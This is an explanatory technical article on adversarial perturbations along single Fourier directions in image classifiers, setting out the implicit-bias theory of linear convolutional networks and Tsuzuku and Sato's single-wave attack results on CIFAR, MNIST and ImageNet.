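# Fourier-direction attacks on convolutional networks as tests of what linear-network theory predicts

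## What is a perturbation along a Fourier direction, and how is its size measured?

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image, scores each class on a fixed list, and predicts the class with the highest score. Small changes to the pixels can alter that prediction, sometimes when a person would hardly notice them. Such a change can follow a Fourier direction, which is a single sine or cosine wave across the whole image with one stripe width and one orientation. Researchers add these waves to images, or limit how much of each wave an attack may contain, to break classifiers and to test a theory of what networks learn.

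The theory concerns linear convolutional networks, which are stacks of convolutions with no nonlinear step between them. Gradient descent, the standard training method, reduces the error through many small adjustments to the weights, and it drives these networks towards predictors with few active frequencies. Such predictors should resist some perturbations and be fragile to others, and we can calculate which. The networks used on photographs are nonlinear, so they may not behave as the linear theory predicts after training. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, hypothesised that similar mechanisms operate in nonlinear networks. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to the Directions*, designed an attack based on the same expectation, but conceded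 that the linear approximation may not hold well in deep networks.

### Networks and attacks

A fully connected layer computes each output as a weighted sum of all the pixels, with a separate weight for every pair of pixel and output. A convolutional layer instead passes a filter, often only 3×3 pixels, over the image and applies the same weights at every position, so shifting the image shifts the output with it. Waves matter for convolutions in particular because a shifted wave is still a wave of the same frequency. A convolution (on an image whose edges wrap around) can therefore change a wave's amplitude and position but not its frequency, whereas a fully connected layer can turn one frequency into another.

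An adversarial perturbation is a small pattern δ that changes the prediction when someone adds it to an image x. "Small" means that some norm of δ, a measure of its size, stays below a chosen bound ε. The cheapest way to find one is to compute the gradient of the loss (the network's error score) with respect to the pixels, and then move every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in smaller steps:

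x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓ loss) )

Here α is the step size, and Π moves the result back into the allowed region around the original image if a step has left it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from up to 100,000 random points around the same image. The final perturbations differed considerably but reached very similar loss values. Mądry and colleagues therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their argument was empirical, and they granted that there might be isolated perturbations with much higher loss that PGD does not find.

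Adversarial training uses such an attack as part of the training loop. In place of the ordinary loss, it minimises the loss on the worst perturbed version of each training image:

minimise over weights: average over images of [ maximum over allowed δ of loss(x + δ) ]

In 2017 this gave 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, and more than 89% on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The method takes a lot of computation because every training step includes an attack, and the trainer has to choose ε and the norm in advance. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) still described it as the state of the art, and its main criticism of the method was the need to choose ε.

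PGD computes a new perturbation for each image, whereas a universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that changes the prediction on many images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built such patterns by going through 10,000 training images. Whenever the current pattern did not change an image's prediction, they added the smallest extra change that did, then shrank the total back under a fixed size limit. With no pixel changing by more than 10 on a scale of about 250, the patterns changed the predictions of six networks of the time on 78% to 94% of 50,000 unseen images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

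The fool ratio is the percentage of inputs whose predicted class changes when the perturbation is added. Computing it doesn't require correct labels. It differs from the error rate because an image that the network already misclassified counts as fooled if the network moves to another class, even the correct one. Tsuzuku and Sato use the fool ratio to evaluate their single Fourier attack, a universal perturbation that consists of one wave, so the attacker chooses only the frequency.

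### The Fourier transform of an image

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. For one colour channel x of N×N pixels, the coefficient at frequency (u, v) is

F(x)[u, v] = (1/N) Σₘ Σₙ x[m, n] · exp(−2πi(um + vn)/N)

with both sums running from 0 to N−1. Each coefficient is a complex number. Its modulus gives the strength of the wave that makes u cycles along one axis and v along the other, and its angle gives the wave's phase, meaning where the crests fall. The coefficient at (0, 0) belongs to no wave at all and records the average brightness.

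The factor 1/N makes the transform unitary, so it preserves inner products, as a rotation of the coordinate axes does. The sum of squared pixel values equals the sum of squared moduli of the coefficients, and a perturbation therefore has the same Euclidean length in either description. Conventions differ between papers, which matters when comparing coefficients. Tsuzuku and Sato define the transform without this factor, so their coefficients for a 224×224 image are 224 times larger.

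Because pixels are real numbers, the Fourier coefficients of an image come in conjugate pairs: F(x)[u, v] and F(x)[N−u, N−v] have the same modulus and opposite angles. A real cosine is the sum of two complex waves that turn in opposite directions, cos θ = (exp(iθ) + exp(−iθ))/2, and their imaginary parts cancel. A real wave therefore occupies two coefficients of equal modulus, and an attacker who changes one must change the other to match, or the pixels will no longer be real. A frequency is its own partner if u and v are each either 0 or N/2, which includes the constant (u = v = 0). *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines its test waves as patterns of length 1 with "up to two" non-zero coefficients.

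Natural images have more energy at low spatial frequencies than at high ones. Their average contrast falls roughly as 1/f, where f is the spatial frequency. *Visual adaptation and the amplitude spectra of radiological images* (2018) describes this falloff as ubiquitous in natural scenes, though the exact slope varies from image to image. Energy is proportional to the square of amplitude, so this agrees with *Natural image statistics for mouse vision* (2022), which reports that the average power spectrum follows 1/f^α with α near 2. Doubling the frequency thus cuts the energy to about a quarter. Yin and colleagues averaged the spectra of the CIFAR-10 validation images and found the same concentration at low frequencies, whereas Gaussian noise is spread evenly. A faint high-frequency wave may therefore be large relative to the image's own content at that frequency, while a low-frequency wave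 of the same amplitude is small relative to the content at its frequency.

Published spectra use two layouts. The formula above numbers frequencies from 0 to N−1, which puts the constant in a corner and the highest frequencies, near N/2, in the middle. Tsuzuku and Sato keep this layout, while Yin and colleagues shift their plots so that low frequencies are in the middle. A Fourier heat map is a grid that shows how often a model errs or changes its prediction when each wave is added. A bright patch in the middle means the model is fragile to fine stripes in Tsuzuku and Sato's plots, but to broad stripes in those of Yin and colleagues.

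### Norms, and what each one counts as small

For a perturbation δ with entries δᵢ, the usual norms are these:

- ℓ1, the sum of the absolute values |δᵢ|;
- ℓ2, the square root of the sum of their squares, which is ordinary length;
- ℓ∞, the largest |δᵢ|.

The Fourier-ℓp norm of a perturbation is the ℓp norm of the moduli of its Fourier coefficients. The Fourier-ℓ1 norm is the sum of these moduli, and the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm is the largest of them. The Fourier-ℓ2 norm equals the ordinary ℓ2 norm, because the unitary Fourier transform preserves length.

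An example with eight samples in a row shows how much the choice matters. In one dimension, the transform has the factor 1/√8 in place of 1/N. The example compares two perturbations of Euclidean length 1. The first is a spike, with value 1 at position 0 and zero elsewhere, and all eight of its coefficients have modulus 1/√8, or about 0.354. The second is the wave 0.5 cos(2π·2n/8), which repeats the values 0.5, 0, −0.5, 0. Its only non-zero coefficients are numbers 2 and 6, which are partners under conjugate symmetry and each have modulus of about 0.707.

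| Norm | Spike | Wave |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fourier-ℓ1 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| Fourier-ℓ∞ | 0.354 | 0.707 |

The wave and the spike have the same ℓ2 norm. In every other norm in the table, one is exactly twice the size of the other, but which one is larger depends on the norm. For example, a pixel bound of ℓ∞ ≤ 0.5 allows the wave but not the spike, while a bound of Fourier-ℓ∞ ≤ 0.5 allows the spike but not the wave.

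The gap becomes very large at the size of real images. Faghri and colleagues used ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 for both pixel and Fourier attacks. As a pixel bound on one 32×32 channel, this allows a wave with an amplitude of eight grey levels. As a Fourier-ℓ∞ bound with the unitary transform, the same ε limits a single wave to an amplitude of half a grey level but allows a single pixel to change from black to white. None of these norms measures what people notice. Faghri and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that, for any common pixel norm and any bound, some permitted perturbation changes what a human sees in the image.

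The norms do measure the damage to a linear predictor well. A linear predictor outputs a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights w, so a perturbation δ changes its output by the inner product ⟨w, δ⟩, whatever the image. The dual norm of w is the largest value of |⟨w, δ⟩| when δ has norm at most 1. The most an attacker with budget ε can change the output is therefore ε times the dual norm.

ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other. If every pixel may move by ε, the best attack moves each one in the direction of its weight's sign, for a total of ε times the sum of |wᵢ|. If the budget limits the sum of the changes, the attacker spends all of it on the pixel with the largest weight. ℓ2 is its own dual, and the best attack there is a scaled copy of w.

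The Fourier-ℓ1 and Fourier-ℓ∞ norms are dual in the same way. Faghri and colleagues prove this from the fact that the Fourier transform preserves inner products, so ⟨w, δ⟩ = ⟨F(w), F(δ)⟩. The argument about pixels then applies to Fourier coefficients, with matching angles in place of matching signs. F(w) has conjugate symmetry, so the best attack's Fourier coefficients do too, which makes the attack a real-valued pattern.

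The spike and the wave can also be used as the weights of two predictors instead of as attacks. A Fourier-ℓ∞ attack, which can change every frequency at once by up to ε each, moves the spike predictor's output by 2.83ε and the wave predictor's by 1.41ε. A Fourier-ℓ1 attack, which can put its whole budget into one frequency, moves them by 0.354ε and 0.707ε respectively. The wave predictor, which has fewer active frequencies, is therefore half as vulnerable to the first attack and twice as vulnerable to the second. Gradient descent on a two-layer linear convolutional network favours predictors with a small Fourier-ℓ1 norm, which is why theory predicts this mix of robustness and fragility.

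A nonlinear network has no single w, but near a given image its input gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each pixel, can stand in for w. Faghri and colleagues show that the duality argument still works if the network is exactly linear everywhere the perturbation can reach. If the output curves within that region, the equivalence fails. Their paper leaves open how training shapes nonlinear networks in general, so experiments are needed to test whether the pattern holds in a deep network trained on photographs.

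## What does the theory of linear convolutional networks predict?

Many linear classifiers can separate the same two sets of images without error, and training ends at one of them. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method and architecture to select one solution among those that fit the training data equally well. An exact result describes this bias for two-layer linear convolutional networks, and the bias determines how large a perturbation the trained network can tolerate.

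### The predictor that gradient descent selects

The layers of a linear network together compute one weighted sum ⟨w, x⟩ of the pixels, where w is the network's end-to-end predictor. A fully connected network and a convolutional network with filters as wide as the image can both produce any w. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* that gradient descent still leads the two networks to different predictors.

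The setting is classification into two classes, with labels y = +1 or −1, on data that some linear classifier can separate. The exponential loss is the sum of exp(−y⟨w, x⟩) over the training points. No finite w brings this loss to zero, because doubling a w that already classifies every point correctly always lowers it further. The weights therefore grow without limit, and the theorem concerns the direction of w as they grow.

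For a network with one full-width convolution and a final linear layer, w converges in direction to the solution of this problem:

minimise ‖F(w)‖₁ subject to yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ ≥ 1 for every training point i

Here ‖F(w)‖₁ is the Fourier-ℓ1 norm of the predictor. With L layers, it becomes the Fourier-ℓ(2/L) norm, where the ℓp norm of a vector z is (Σ|zₖ|ᵖ)^(1/p). Three layers give p = 2/3 and four give p = 1/2. The smaller p is, the more strongly the norm favours predictors with few active frequencies. For L above 2 the problem is no longer convex, and Gunasekar and colleagues proved only that w converges to a stationary point, where no small permitted change lowers the norm to first order.

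A fully connected linear network of any depth instead minimises the ℓ2 norm of w under the same constraints. The solution is the hard-margin support vector machine, a standard classifier that predates deep learning.

### Why convolution favours few frequencies

Because a wrap-around convolution never turns one frequency into another, each layer multiplies each Fourier coefficient by a number of its own. The spectrum of the end-to-end predictor is therefore the product, frequency by frequency, of the spectra of the layers:

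F(w)[k] = F(w₁)[k] · F(w₂)[k] · … · F(w_L)[k]

The theory also relies on gradient descent's tendency towards small weights. Gunasekar and colleagues showed that gradient descent on the exponential loss drives the layers' weights towards a stationary point of the problem of minimising total squared weight while separating the data. The remaining step is to calculate how much squared weight a given predictor requires.

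In a two-layer network, a Fourier coefficient of w with modulus b is the product of one coefficient from each layer, with moduli a₁ and a₂ satisfying a₁a₂ = b. These two coefficients add a₁² + a₂² to the squared norm of the weights. This sum is at least 2a₁a₂ = 2b, with equality when both moduli are √b. Summed over all frequencies, the smallest squared norm that produces w is therefore twice the ℓ1 norm of its Fourier coefficients. With L layers, the minimum at each frequency is L·b^(2/L), reached when every layer's coefficient has modulus b^(1/L).

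In a two-layer network, one coefficient of size 1 has a penalty of 2, and so do four coefficients of size 1/4 in total, so spreading the weight out has no advantage. In a three-layer network, the single coefficient has a penalty of 3 and the four small ones have a total penalty of about 4.8. For a single layer, the penalty is the squared length, which is 1 for the single coefficient and 0.25 for the four small ones.

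This does not happen in a fully connected network, because its first layer can combine all the pixels into one hidden unit and the later layers only rescale it. The weights then form one product across the layers instead of one per frequency. The smallest sum of squared weights that produces w is L·‖w‖₂^(2/L), so depth changes the exponent but not which w needs the smallest weights. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, accordingly reports a bias towards low-rank weight matrices in fully connected linear networks. It also covers diagonal networks, in which each layer multiplies each input by a separate number and training favours predictors that use few inputs. A full-width linear convolutional network is a diagonal network whose inputs are Fourier coefficients.

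### From the smallest norm to the greatest robustness

The link to robustness takes only a few lines. Write ‖w‖* for the norm of the predictor that is dual to the attack's norm. The classifier gets a training point right when y⟨w, x⟩ is positive, and the worst perturbation of size ε lowers this number by ε‖w‖*. The largest perturbation size that the classifier tolerates on its whole training set is therefore

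tolerance = minᵢ yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ / ‖w‖*

This ratio is also the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point, measured in the attack's norm. The classifier with the largest margin is therefore the most robust. Multiplying w by a positive constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so we can scale w until the smallest yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ equals 1. The margin is then 1/‖w‖*, so the most robust classifier is the one with the smallest ‖w‖* under this scaling.

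Faghri and colleagues took this equivalence from a 2009 textbook on robust optimisation by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, and combined it with the theorem on convolutional networks. Gradient descent on a two-layer linear convolutional network minimises the Fourier-ℓ1 norm of w, which is the dual of the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm. Such a network is therefore maximally robust to Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations, meaning that no other linear classifier can classify all the training points correctly under larger perturbations. By the same argument, a fully connected linear network is maximally robust to ℓ2 perturbations.

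Robustness depends on the optimiser as well as the architecture. Faghri and colleagues showed that, for a plain linear model, coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, leads to maximal robustness against pixel ℓ∞ attacks. They also showed that sign gradient descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, leads to maximal robustness against pixel ℓ1 attacks.

### One training point, worked through

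In a small example, the only training point is a row of four pixels, x = (3, 1, 1, 1), with label +1. The unitary Fourier transform of four samples has a factor of 1/2, so the constant coefficient is (3 + 1 + 1 + 1)/2 = 3. The other three coefficients are each 1, so the spectrum of x is also (3, 1, 1, 1).

The fully connected solution is the shortest w with ⟨w, x⟩ = 1, which is a scaled copy of x, (3, 1, 1, 1)/12. The convolutional solution is the w with the same score whose Fourier coefficients have the smallest sum of moduli. A unit of weight on the constant coefficient adds 3 to the score, while a unit on any other coefficient adds 1. All the weight therefore goes on the constant coefficient, which gives w = (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6).

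| | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrum of w | (1/4, 1/12, 1/12, 1/12) | (1/3, 0, 0, 0) |
| Fourier-ℓ1 norm of w | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Fourier-ℓ∞ norm of w | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Fourier-ℓ∞ size tolerated | 2 | 3 |
| Fourier-ℓ1 size tolerated | 4 | 3 |
| ℓ2 size tolerated | 3.46 | 3 |

Two perturbations illustrate the tolerances. Subtracting 4 from the first pixel changes every Fourier coefficient by 2 and gives the pixel values (−1, 1, 1, 1). The fully connected score falls to 0, which is the decision boundary, while the convolutional score is still 1/3. Subtracting 1.5 from every pixel changes only the constant coefficient, by 3. The convolutional score then falls to 0, while the fully connected score is still 1/4.

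The constant has the largest coefficient in this example, but a wave could have it instead. If we flip the signs of the second and fourth pixels, x becomes (3, −1, 1, −1) and its spectrum becomes (1, 1, 3, 1). The tolerances stay the same, but the convolutional predictor now relies entirely on the finest stripes that four pixels can hold.

### What is a theorem and what is a tendency

The theory predicts that convolutional networks should be better than fully connected networks trained on the same data at resisting perturbations spread over all frequencies, but worse at resisting perturbations concentrated at a single frequency.

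For two-layer linear networks, the prediction about spread-out perturbations has been proved. The convolutional network has the largest possible Fourier-ℓ∞ tolerance on the training points, so a fully connected network can match that tolerance but not exceed it.

The prediction about single frequencies is weaker. Training minimises the sum of the moduli in the spectrum of w, while the tolerance to a Fourier-ℓ1 attack is limited by the largest modulus. A predictor with few active frequencies usually has a large maximum modulus, because the whole score comes from those few frequencies. With one training point, the convolutional network never does better than the fully connected one against such attacks.

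With two training points, the convolutional network can be more robust than the fully connected one in both the Fourier-ℓ1 and Fourier-ℓ∞ norms. One example uses two images of 2×2 pixels, both with label +1, with spectra (0, 2, 2, 0) and (2, 0, −3, 0). (At this size every frequency is its own conjugate partner, so the coefficients are real.) The convolutional solution has the spectrum (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), and the fully connected solution has roughly (0.41, 0.56, −0.06, 0). The convolutional network tolerates perturbations up to a Fourier-ℓ1 size of 2, against 1.79 for the fully connected network, and up to a Fourier-ℓ∞ size of 1, against 0.97. A convolutional network that resisted single waves well would therefore be surprising, but it wouldn't contradict any theorem.

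Even the guarantee for spread-out perturbations disappears with a third layer. In the example with x = (3, 1, 1, 1), the predictor with spectrum (0, 0, 1, 0) uses one of the weakest frequencies. It still meets the definition of a stationary point that Gunasekar and colleagues use for deeper networks, because for p below 1 the definition puts no condition on the coefficients that are zero. The theorem therefore does not rule out that training ends at this predictor, whose Fourier-ℓ∞ tolerance is only 1, half that of the fully connected network.

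### A test on synthetic data

Faghri and colleagues tested their corollary on artificial data, drawing training points from a normal distribution in d = 100 dimensions and labelling them with a random linear classifier. They varied the ratio of dimensions to training points, d/n, from 1 to 32 by reducing the number of points from 100 to about three. They trained two-layer linear convolutional networks for 10,000 steps, with three random seeds and a search over learning rates. Then they looked for the largest ε at which their Fourier-ℓ∞ attack still changed no training point's class. For comparison, they computed the exact minimum-norm solution by convex optimisation.

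A linear model trained with an explicit penalty on its Fourier-ℓ1 norm came close to the exact solution. The convolutional network, which had no such penalty, approached the solution slowly and had not quite reached it by the end of training. The paper attributed the remaining gap to limited training time.

In his doctoral thesis, *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning*, Faghri (2022) investigated the gap further. Its size depended on the learning rate and the scale of the initial weights. Tuning that scale removed the gap in two dimensions, but the right scale was harder to find in 100 dimensions. Higher numerical precision made no difference, and he found no error in the Fourier transform's scaling or the convolution code. He still thought finite training time was the likely cause, but acknowledged that the original theorem might be missing a condition.

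I'd call this decent support for the corollary under conditions close to those of the proof.

The experiment was small, though, and used random normal data, which, unlike photographs, have no preferred frequencies. It also included no Fourier-ℓ1 attack, so it did not test the prediction about single frequencies, even for linear networks.

### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee for two-layer networks rests on several conditions, most of which practical image classifiers do not meet.

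- A linear classifier must be able to separate the training data. A linear classifier for 32×32 colour images has only 3,072 weights, far fewer than CIFAR-10 has training images, so nothing guarantees this for photographs.
- The filters must be as wide as the image and wrap around its edges. Gunasekar and colleagues expected similar behaviour with zeros around the border, but warned that small filters can change the bias. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) finds the same divide in linear convolutional denoisers: with full-width filters the frequencies evolve independently during training, and with narrower ones they constrain each other.
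- The network has one input channel, one filter per layer and one output. Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, relaxed part of this for two-layer networks. With single-channel images, extra filters do not change which predictors are cheap. With colour images, full-width filters and enough of them, the cost adds up one length per frequency, taken across the colour channels. That favours few frequencies but not few colours.
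- Training must go on indefinitely. The proof takes for granted that the loss goes to zero and that the weights, the gradients and the phases of the Fourier coefficients all settle down.
- The guarantee covers the training points only. A new image may lie much closer to the decision boundary.

*A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi, 2020) later proved the same result with fewer assumptions about convergence, for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It also covered regression, where the weights stay finite and the solution depends on their initial values. For a class of networks that includes diagonal ones, small initial weights lead to a solution close to minimum ℓ1 norm, and large ones to a solution close to minimum ℓ2 norm. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*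 (2026) aims to extend the analysis to realistic step sizes for diagonal networks with more than two layers.

The frequencies the network uses depend on where the training data make the classes easiest to separate, as the example with flipped signs showed. The theory alone does not determine them, and Faghri and colleagues note that their corollary does not distinguish low frequencies from high ones. The theory also does not guarantee that the maximal robustness is large. If two training images from opposite classes differ by at most r at every frequency, no classifier can tolerate a Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbation of r/2 on both, because each image could then move to the midpoint between them. When r is small, even the most robust linear classifier is therefore fragile.

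### Extending the argument to nonlinear networks

Faghri and colleagues' extension to a nonlinear classifier f, with the input gradient ∇f in place of w, requires f to be exactly linear within some distance ξ of every training point. For any ε below ξ, the classifier then tolerates perturbations of size ε if

yᵢ f(xᵢ) > ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖* for every training point i

Each training point now has its own gradient, so a point with a large score may also have a steep gradient and therefore a small tolerance. To recover an ordinary maximum-margin problem, the proof also requires the gradient norm to be the same near all the data.

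Gradient masking is an extreme failure of this local linearity, in which the output is almost flat at the training point but changes sharply a little further away. The formula then overestimates how large a perturbation the network can tolerate, and an attack that follows the gradient may fail because the gradient is close to zero.

A larger gap is that none of these theorems shows that gradient descent makes the Fourier-ℓ1 norm of ∇f small in a nonlinear network. Gunasekar and colleagues expected networks with parallel filters, pooling and nonlinear activations to have a related bias, though not exactly the same one. Experiments on deep networks can test that expectation.

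### What a fair test needs

The theory's predictions compare convolutional networks with fully connected ones, so a test needs both, trained on the same images with the same loss and optimiser for long enough to fit their training data. Showing that a single wave fools a convolutional network does not confirm the theory, because every classifier fails under a large enough perturbation.

The networks also need similar accuracy, because tolerance depends on the score yf(x) as well as on the gradient, and a network that separates the classes poorly has low scores even before an attack. A network that gives every image the same class has a fool ratio of zero, even though it is useless as a classifier.

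The test needs both Fourier norms because the convolutional network is predicted to be more robust than the fully connected one under a Fourier-ℓ∞ bound and less robust under a Fourier-ℓ1 bound. A network that was more robust to every kind of perturbation would also pass a test that used only the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm. The two measurements can be combined by dividing the tolerated Fourier-ℓ∞ size by the tolerated Fourier-ℓ1 size. For a linear predictor, the score cancels and the ratio depends only on the shape of the spectrum. In the four-pixel example, the ratio is 1 for the convolutional network and 0.5 for the fully connected one. For deep networks, a weak attack can make the tolerated sizes look too large, so each attack needs many steps and several starting points to guard against gradient masking.

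## Can one Fourier wave fool a deep convolutional network on most images?

A single Fourier wave can fool a deep convolutional network on most small photographs. In a 2019 CVPR paper, Tsuzuku and Sato added the same faint stripes to every CIFAR-10 image and changed 51% to 82% of the predictions of four convolutional networks. On ImageNet, stripes of the same strength changed fewer than half of the predictions, and changing most of them required twice the strength. Tsuzuku and Sato tried stripes because of a property of convolution that holds for any weights, trained or not, so their argument is separate from the theory about gradient descent, although both concern single frequencies.

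### What a convolution does to a wave

Take a row of N pixels whose ends join up, and a filter with weights h[k]. The output at position n is the sum of h[k]·x[n−k] over k. If the input is the complex wave x[n] = exp(2πifn/N), the output is

y[n] = Σₖ h[k] · exp(2πif(n−k)/N) = [ Σₖ h[k] · exp(−2πifk/N) ] · x[n]

The bracket does not depend on n. The convolution returns the same wave, multiplied everywhere by one number, H(f).

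The filter (1, 1, 1) adds each pixel in a row of eight to its two neighbours, which multiplies a wave of frequency f by H(f) = 1 + 2cos(2πf/8). For frequencies 0 to 4, H(f) is 3, 2.41, 1, −0.41 and −1. The filter therefore triples a constant row, leaves the pattern 1, 0, −1, 0 unchanged, and reverses the sign of the finest stripes (1, −1, 1, −1).

These multipliers also show which small change disturbs the output most. The squared length of the output is the sum of |H(f)|² times the squared modulus of the input's coefficient at f, so an input of length 1 produces an output no longer than the largest |H(f)|, and a wave at that frequency reaches this limit. For the filter (1, 1, 1), a constant row of length 1 produces an output of length 3, whereas a single pixel of value 1 becomes three such pixels, with length 1.73. Depth increases the most amplified wave's lead, since a second identical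 layer squares the multipliers and the two lengths become 9 and 4.36.

The weights determine which wave grows most. Flipping the signs of the outer two weights changes the multipliers to −1, −0.41, 1, 2.41 and 3, so the finest stripes grow most.

### From one filter to a network

A real layer has many input and output channels, with a filter for every pair, so each frequency has a small matrix G(f) of multipliers instead of a single number. If the input is one wave with amplitudes a = (a₁, a₂, a₃) in the red, green and blue channels, the output is the same wave with amplitudes G(f)a. Tsuzuku and Sato proved that the input patterns a layer amplifies most, its leading singular vectors, can always be chosen to be single waves, each with a fixed mix of colours. Stacking layers multiplies these matrices at each frequency, so the result holds at any depth.

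Two common components, skip connections and batch normalisation, leave it intact. A skip connection adds the layer's input to its output, which adds 1 to every multiplier, so the filter above would have multipliers of 4, 3.41, 2, 0.59 and 0. After training, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds a fixed offset. We can fold the multiplication into the previous layer's weights, and the offset cancels when we compare an image with its perturbed version.

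The propositions assume filters that wrap around the edges, layers that visit every position, and no activation functions. Layers that skip positions need a combination of a few waves instead of one. Activation functions are a bigger problem for the argument. The usual one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, so it turns the row 1, 0, −1, 0 into 1, 0, 0, 0. The original row has a single frequency, but the new row has three, because it is the sum of a constant 0.25 (frequency zero), the original wave at half strength, and a wave of twice the frequency.

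To get past this, Tsuzuku and Sato relied on an earlier explanation of adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had hypothesized that deep networks behave much like linear classifiers and that different networks learn similar functions. If they were right, a wave that strongly disturbs the linear version of a network should also disturb the real network and many others, on many images.

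### The single Fourier attack

The attacker chooses a frequency (u, v) and a size ε. With θ = 2π(um + vn)/N at pixel (m, n), the pattern is a multiple of

(1 + i) · exp(iθ) + (1 − i) · exp(−iθ) = 2√2 · cos(θ + π/4)

The second term on the left is the conjugate partner of the first. The attacker scales the cosine so that no pixel changes by more than ε, adds the same stripes to all three colour channels, and clips any value outside the range from black to white. Choosing the partner frequency (N−u, N−v) instead shifts the stripes by a quarter of a wavelength, giving a pattern orthogonal to the first. A 32×32 image therefore has 1,024 possible patterns, and a 224×224 image has 50,176. The attack does not tune the stripes separately for each colour channel, so it is weaker than the best single wave the propositions allow.

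To find a good frequency, the attacker sends the classifier a batch of images with and without the wave and counts how many predicted labels differ. This requires no access to weights, gradients or class probabilities. Tsuzuku and Sato tried every frequency this way and picked the one with the highest fool ratio.

Tsuzuku and Sato also suggested searching with fewer queries by using Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each query using earlier results. This method works well on functions that vary smoothly, and neighbouring frequencies have similar effects because a small filter must respond to them similarly. For example, on a row of 32 pixels, the filter (1, 1, 1) multiplies frequencies 0, 1 and 2 by 3, 2.96 and 2.85. Tsuzuku and Sato checked this by training 3×3 filters to respond as strongly as possible to one chosen wave, and the filters also responded strongly to nearby frequencies.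 The search is also small, because the attacker chooses only two whole numbers, compared with 150,528 pixel values for an unrestricted pattern on ImageNet.

### How many predictions one wave changes

Tsuzuku and Sato attacked LeNet (a small design from the 1990s), VGG (a plain stack of convolutions), and WideResNet and DenseNet (both with skip connections). They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). The table gives the fool ratio of the chosen wave in per cent, followed in brackets by the ratio for random noise under the same pixel bound.

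| Data and pixel bound | LeNet | WideResNet | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30/255 | 0.4 (0.1) | 90.2 (55.8) | 0.1 (0.0) | 0.2 (0.1) |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30/255 | 12.5 (5.4) | 48.1 (11.4) | 83.7 (8.3) | 56.9 (12.6) |
| SVHN, 30/255 | 64.9 (3.1) | 90.8 (5.2) | 0.0 (0.0) | 50.5 (4.6) |
| CIFAR-10, 10/255 | 63.3 (5.0) | 82.3 (8.1) | 72.2 (6.8) | 50.7 (5.4) |
| CIFAR-100, 10/255 | 83.4 (13.0) | 93.7 (26.4) | 95.8 (25.9) | 72.3 (22.5) |

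The attack had strong, consistent effects across networks on CIFAR but failed almost completely on MNIST. The wave had little effect on three of the four MNIST networks. The fourth, WideResNet, had a 90.2% fooling rate, but plain random noise also changed more than half of its predictions, so that rate is weak evidence of sensitivity to waves in particular. Tsuzuku and Sato suspected that MNIST is so uniform and easy that networks learn the true signal well enough for a wave not to affect them.

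VGG's zero on SVHN may have occurred because the network was giving every image the same class. The paper reports no clean accuracy that would rule this out. *Absum* (Kanai, Ida and colleagues, 2019) reports that ResNet-18 collapsed in this way on SVHN under some training settings, because about 20% of the images show the digit 1.

LeNet and DenseNet often resisted the attacks better than the other two networks. Tsuzuku and Sato attributed this to LeNet and DenseNet's max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small block and so mix frequencies. That explanation is doubtful, since the standard VGG design has five max-pooling layers and VGG was the most fragile network on CIFAR-100.

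For ImageNet, they averaged the results of four networks over all frequencies and used a single fixed wave for every image and network. They compared this wave with the best optimised universal perturbation that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had published for each network.

| Perturbation | GoogLeNet | ResNet | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, 10/255 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
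| Single wave, 10/255 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 49.7 | 36.8 |
| Optimised universal, 10/255 | 45.5 | 49.7 | 64.8 | 56.0 |
| Random noise, 20/255 | 14.9 | 16.1 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
| Single wave, 20/255 | 62.3 | 68.5 | 76.3 | 63.5 |

Tsuzuku and Sato called the wave "comparable" to the optimised patterns. It reached between two thirds and four fifths of those patterns' fool ratio, which is good for a pattern with two adjustable numbers. The comparison is somewhat favourable to the wave, though, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had computed the optimised patterns for other trained networks, on which they worked considerably better.

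Replacing each value of the wave with +ε or −ε, according to its sign, raised the fool ratio by 1 to 10 percentage points at ε = 10/255. At ε = 20/255, it raised the ratio on two networks and slightly lowered it on the other two. The replacement produces a square wave, which contains several frequencies and has a larger ℓ2 norm, so the gains are not evidence about a single frequency.

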